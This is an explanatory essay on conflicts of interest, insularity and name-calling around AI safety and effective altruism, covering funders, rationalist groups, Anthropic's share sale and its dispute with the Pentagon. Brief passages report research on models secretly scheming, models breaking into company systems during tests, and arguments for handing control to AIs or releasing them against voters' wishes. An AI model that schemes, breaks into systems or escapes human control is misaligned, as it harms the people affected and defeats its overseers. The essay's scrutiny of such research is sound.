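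AI safety researchers have many such connections. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has hired people from the labs, from Coefficient Giving and from 80,000 Hours. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is a former OpenAI researcher and is married to an adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these ties in good faith, but good faith does little to correct an assumption nobody has noticed.

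Krueger has asked researchers outside universities why they don't publish at machine-learning conferences. One common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify.

This separation has had some drawbacks. Many newcomers to AI safety study mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Language-processing researchers complain that these newcomers ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods, which wastes effort but doesn't make the results wrong.

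A more serious criticism concerns research on "scheming", where a model secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared this research to 1970s work on ape language, in which scientists who hoped chimpanzees could use sentences read too much into the animals' gestures. The critics pointed out that a small, overlapping group had written most of the scheming papers, and that people who already fear powerful AI may interpret ambiguous behaviour as scheming. They took the danger seriously and wanted stricter experiments. Models have since broken into real companies' systems during tests, so the community was right to expect serious misbehaviour, but a break-in alone does not show that a model was scheming.

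The usual reply is that academic peer review is no better. Reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and so many have used ChatGPT to do their reviews that ICML, a major conference, publicly condemned it. Researchers throughout machine learning now post papers online before review. Academics also marry one another and depend on a few funders. We can't say whether the AI safety community is more insular than an ordinary research field, because no one has done a study like Ahmed and her colleagues' on such a field.

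Employers distort research too, sometimes by understating dangers that a forum post might exaggerate. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a far lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

The movement's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, a publication that has criticised its influence by name. That is reassuring, though it is only one example. In a later essay, Transformer added that the field had assumed a small group of very clever people could prevent disaster quietly, without public input. This left lobbyists and populist politicians to explain the subject to everyone else.

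### When groups turn inward

A few rationalist groups have seriously harmed their members. Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people connected to such groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*. The most notorious group is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths. Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, developed its own theory of psychology and ended with factions fighting one another through occult rituals. In Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, one man gained great control over the others.

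Brennan describes the wider community as "remarkably functional" and asks what made these groups different. Their members spent much of their time discussing psychology and one another's motives. One person recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to betray one's comrades. Healthier groups focused on things outside the group. At Benton House, an early rationalist group house, residents wrote forum posts, learned to drive and found programming jobs.

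Mike Blume arrived at Benton House depressed, lonely and unemployed, and believed that the future depended on his getting out of bed to learn programming. Outsiders often worry about people this vulnerable and devoted, but the group helped him learn a skill and become more stable. Similarly, within Leverage, teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to stay healthier than teams that spent their days analysing one another.

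The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches workshops on clear thinking, is not really an exception, even though its subject is psychology. It mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help.

Many people in the harmful groups were poor, mentally ill or cut off from their families, so they had nowhere else to go. They had often also lost trust in ordinary experts. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, said, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

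Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever a convincing argument implies. This habit helped them recognise the threats from COVID-19 and AI early, but it is dangerous when the argument is wrong and nobody outside the group can say so. Brennan believes the Zizians turned violent because they accepted an obscure version of decision theory under which they should always escalate when threatened.

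Brennan is a rationalist and knew some of the interviewees, which probably made them more candid but may have made Brennan more sympathetic to the community. There are no former Zizians to interview, so Brennan calls that part of the account speculative. According to Brennan, the community keeps producing inward-looking groups, most of which only waste time. Long talks about feelings are therefore a warning sign but a poor predictor of abuse.

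A lab's safety team has more in common with Benton House. The team has models to test and code that fails when somebody is wrong, and its members earn enough to leave. People who think extinction is near but can't get a job preventing it may be at greater risk. According to Brennan, some of them attach themselves to any project that seems like it might help.

### Anthropic's shares

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists had too many ties to the industry to restrain it and were too willing to let AI inherit the future. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. The financial ties are substantial. Share sales by Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies could bring the movement far more money than it has had since the collapse of FTX, according to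 *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026).

People who pledge their shares to charity still have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Suppose an engineer with $10 million of shares has promised the same proportion to charity. If strict regulation halves the share price, the engineer loses $1 million and the charities lose $4 million. An effective altruist might care more about the charities' loss, and oppose the regulation without feeling guilty.

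Friendship may also lead to leniency. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, written for fellow rationalists and effective altruists, says members of these communities are lenient towards lab employees because they see them as "in our tribe". The employees may be their housemates, neighbours or old school friends.

However, some people with ties to the movement oppose the companies. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to criticise OpenAI, and 80,000 Hours warns readers away from most jobs at the labs. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the rationalist commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture but still considers it inadequate. Researchers could test the charge by comparing how organisations with effective altruist funding respond to similar conduct at Anthropic and at a lab in which their donors own no shares,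 but nobody seems to have done this.

Critics rarely count the effective altruists on a lab's staff. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, says Anthropic now employs many newly rich people who are effective altruists, are "hiding in plain sight" or are at least curious about the movement. These categories are so broad that they can include an employee who denies any connection, since that person could be hiding it.

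### Would utilitarians let AI replace us?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the movement's philosophy is the greater danger. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he considers total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total wellbeing of all beings that can feel. On this view, if AI systems can feel and would gain more happiness than people from the same amount of electricity, they should have it. Taken far enough, this reasoning could leave nothing for humans. Hendrycks cites a paper in which the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider a compromise where AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest.

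He doesn't claim that lab employees want to kill anyone, and says that none of the people he names may endorse extinction. He worries about what they would do if they had to choose. For example, if voters decided to keep humans permanently in control, a utilitarian who thought AIs would govern better might be tempted to release them anyway.

Hendrycks's evidence about actual staff is weak. He cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because it will be fitter to survive. He mentions no survey behind these figures, and they cover AI professionals in general, so they don't show how many such people work at frontier labs or have ties to effective altruism. Hendrycks also notes that Dario Amodei once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, and that Amanda Askell,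 who leads work on Claude's personality at Anthropic, used to be married to William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. These personal ties are weak evidence that the people involved share the same views about the fate of humanity.

He could have used better evidence about the movement as a whole, such as the 2019 EA Survey. About 81% of its respondents leaned towards consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and most of those chose its utilitarian form. But most respondents did not work at AI labs, and people can find a theory broadly convincing without accepting everything that follows from it.

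Effective altruists reply that they worry about human extinction more than almost anyone. They add that a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals rather than happiness, so even someone who wanted blissful machines would have to solve alignment first. This is a good answer to the charge of recklessness, but it doesn't fully answer Hendrycks, who also fears what utilitarians would do with an AI they trusted. He quotes people connected with the think tank Forethought who have defended handing some control to AIs, though they don't work at a lab.

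Anthropic's constitution for Claude is evidence against this. The document, published in January 2026 with Askell as a main author, tells Claude not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning, and never to help disempower humanity. It cannot show what its writers privately believe, and the company could change it, but it is better evidence of what Askell is teaching the model than her former marriage is.

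Hendrycks has conflicts of interest too, though they don't make his argument about utilitarianism wrong. Open Philanthropy gave his centre several million dollars in 2022 and 2023, and he has advised xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

### Labels in place of arguments

People can avoid examining an argument about AI by naming the group it seems to come from. "Doomer" was slang for people who expected the world to run out of oil before it became a word for people who fear AI. It now covers anyone from a protester who expects extinction by 2030 to an engineer who found a bad test result. Goertzel used it to discount Jacob Coxon's warning.

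"Accelerationist" began as a critic's term for a school of radical philosophy. Guillaume Verdon and his friends adopted a version of it as a label for themselves, and their opponents went back to using it as an accusation. Hendrycks, for instance, says accelerationists accept human extinction and quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who did say something close to that. But an engineer may want to release a medical model sooner because they estimate it would save lives, and refuting Sutton doesn't address that estimate.

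In 2026, US officials began using "effective altruist" as an insult during a dispute over military use of Claude. They had first attacked AI safeguards as "woke". Angelo (2026), in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used that word in a January speech and in February gave Anthropic until the end of the week to accept the military's terms or lose $200 million.

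Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says the company supported every lawful national security use of Claude except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company maintained that Claude was not ready for safe use in either role, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The claim about weapons is partly technical, and officials could have answered it by testing how often the model picks the wrong target.

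Hegseth's public answer was about ideology. *Department of War*, an EA Forum post, reproduces his 27 February statement, in which he accuses Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and mocks its terms of service as "defective altruism". President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", according to Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon's top technology official called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* notes. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

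The government also had an argument that did not depend on the label. It said the military, not a private supplier, should decide which uses of its tools are safe. People can reasonably disagree about that without any reference to effective altruism. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that government lawyers told the court the designation was a response to Anthropic's limits on military use, not to its public criticism.

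Judge Rita Lin thought the government's measures against Anthropic looked like punishment for speech. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her saying that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command. She later ruled against the government in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), calling the official record behind the measures "slim".

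A different court reached the opposite result on a parallel designation made under another rule. Appeals judges in Washington sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority thought officials reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the military had authorised. Engineers can investigate that fear, for example by checking whether the military could detect a change to the model it was running.

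By then the label had spread beyond the contract. In mid-September, shortly after Coxon's resignation, the department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) argue that attacking the movement had become a way to discredit public worry about AI before it led to laws. They cite a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. At most a tiny fraction of those people can belong to the movement, which has some tens of thousands of members.

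In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Shyam Sankar (2026) compared effective altruists to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to impose it. Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. It is fair to ask who gave a small community the right to steer AI, and Transformer has asked this too. But the comparison with Lenin doesn't help determine whether a particular model conceals its actions.

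### Do engineers hide their ties?

Attacks like these give engineers a reason to keep quiet about their ties. In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an EA Forum writer describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. William MacAskill wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that much of the movement had adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX collapsed.

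Accelerationists may have similar reasons to stay silent. Hendrycks mentions Michael Druggan, who announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy".

Nobody appears to have measured how many engineers conceal a tie to a movement or avoid safety topics because of a label. The impressions above come from people who are unusually interested in the question. Some people may have dropped a label for reasons other than concealment, such as changing their minds about malaria charities or finding that "AI safety" described their job better. Engineers may also avoid a topic because their company's reviewers are unlikely to approve a paper on it. The former OpenAI researcher said this shaped the projects people took on.

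Researchers could use a list experiment to estimate how many engineers hide ties to a movement, without asking any individual to admit it. Half the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with those four plus "I have hidden a tie to a movement from colleagues". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, the estimate is that about 20% of engineers have hidden a tie. The method needs many participants. With 500 in each group and typical variation in the answers, the true figure could be from about 8% to 32%.

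### Which safeguards have people tried?

Keivan Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of eight principles for AI safety research, each scored on three levels. Researchers would have to report worst cases as well as averages, list what they are unsure about, and have someone independent check their main claims. Meeting the code would show only that outsiders can check the research, not that a system is safe.

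Navaie has tried the scoring on eight published papers. Agreement between raters, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.79:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters would agree 40% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.79 means they agreed about 87% of the time. So people can apply the rules fairly consistently, but this doesn't show that following them prevents mistakes. In a separate pilot of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Navaie scored them alone, and a larger study with a second scorer is under way. No lab is known to have adopted the code. The first company to do so would publish its uncertainties while its rivals kept theirs private.

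Declaring interests is already common in journals, and 80,000 Hours and Transformer both disclose ties to Coefficient Giving. But disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid when the other person guessed too high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose how they were paid. Perhaps they felt a warning entitled them to exaggerate, and their listeners did not discount the advice enough.

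If researchers had to declare their philosophical affiliations, critics could also use those declarations for name-calling. Requiring researchers to declare shares, grants and recent employers instead would reveal most of the conflicts of interest that matter.

Labs have tried some outside review. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute test frontier models, and according to Mowshowitz, METR has questioned the methods behind a lab's risk report. However, the labs control much of the reviewers' access, and METR belongs to the same social circle as many of the people whose work it checks. Reviewers from aviation safety or mainstream computer science would share fewer assumptions with the labs but would take longer to learn the subject.

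In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics discuss the risk for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed at roughly 0.1%. Contact with outsiders helped the groups identify which future evidence would change their minds, but their estimates remained far apart.

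California law protects employees who report dangers, but it covers few of them and does not help people who fear losing friends. In 2022 the effective altruism movement offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of itself and received hundreds of entries. FTX collapsed within weeks of the results, and the movement's leaders were badly unprepared. Judges in a contest reward criticism they already find persuasive, which may not be the criticism a group most needs.

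An engineer can decide how to analyse a safety test before seeing the result, without anyone's permission. Particle physicists often do this with experiments so that their hopes can't influence the method. The engineer with one bad safety run and two good ones has already seen the results, but could still write down what would count as a faulty test and ask a colleague from outside the movement to apply that standard without knowing which runs passed.
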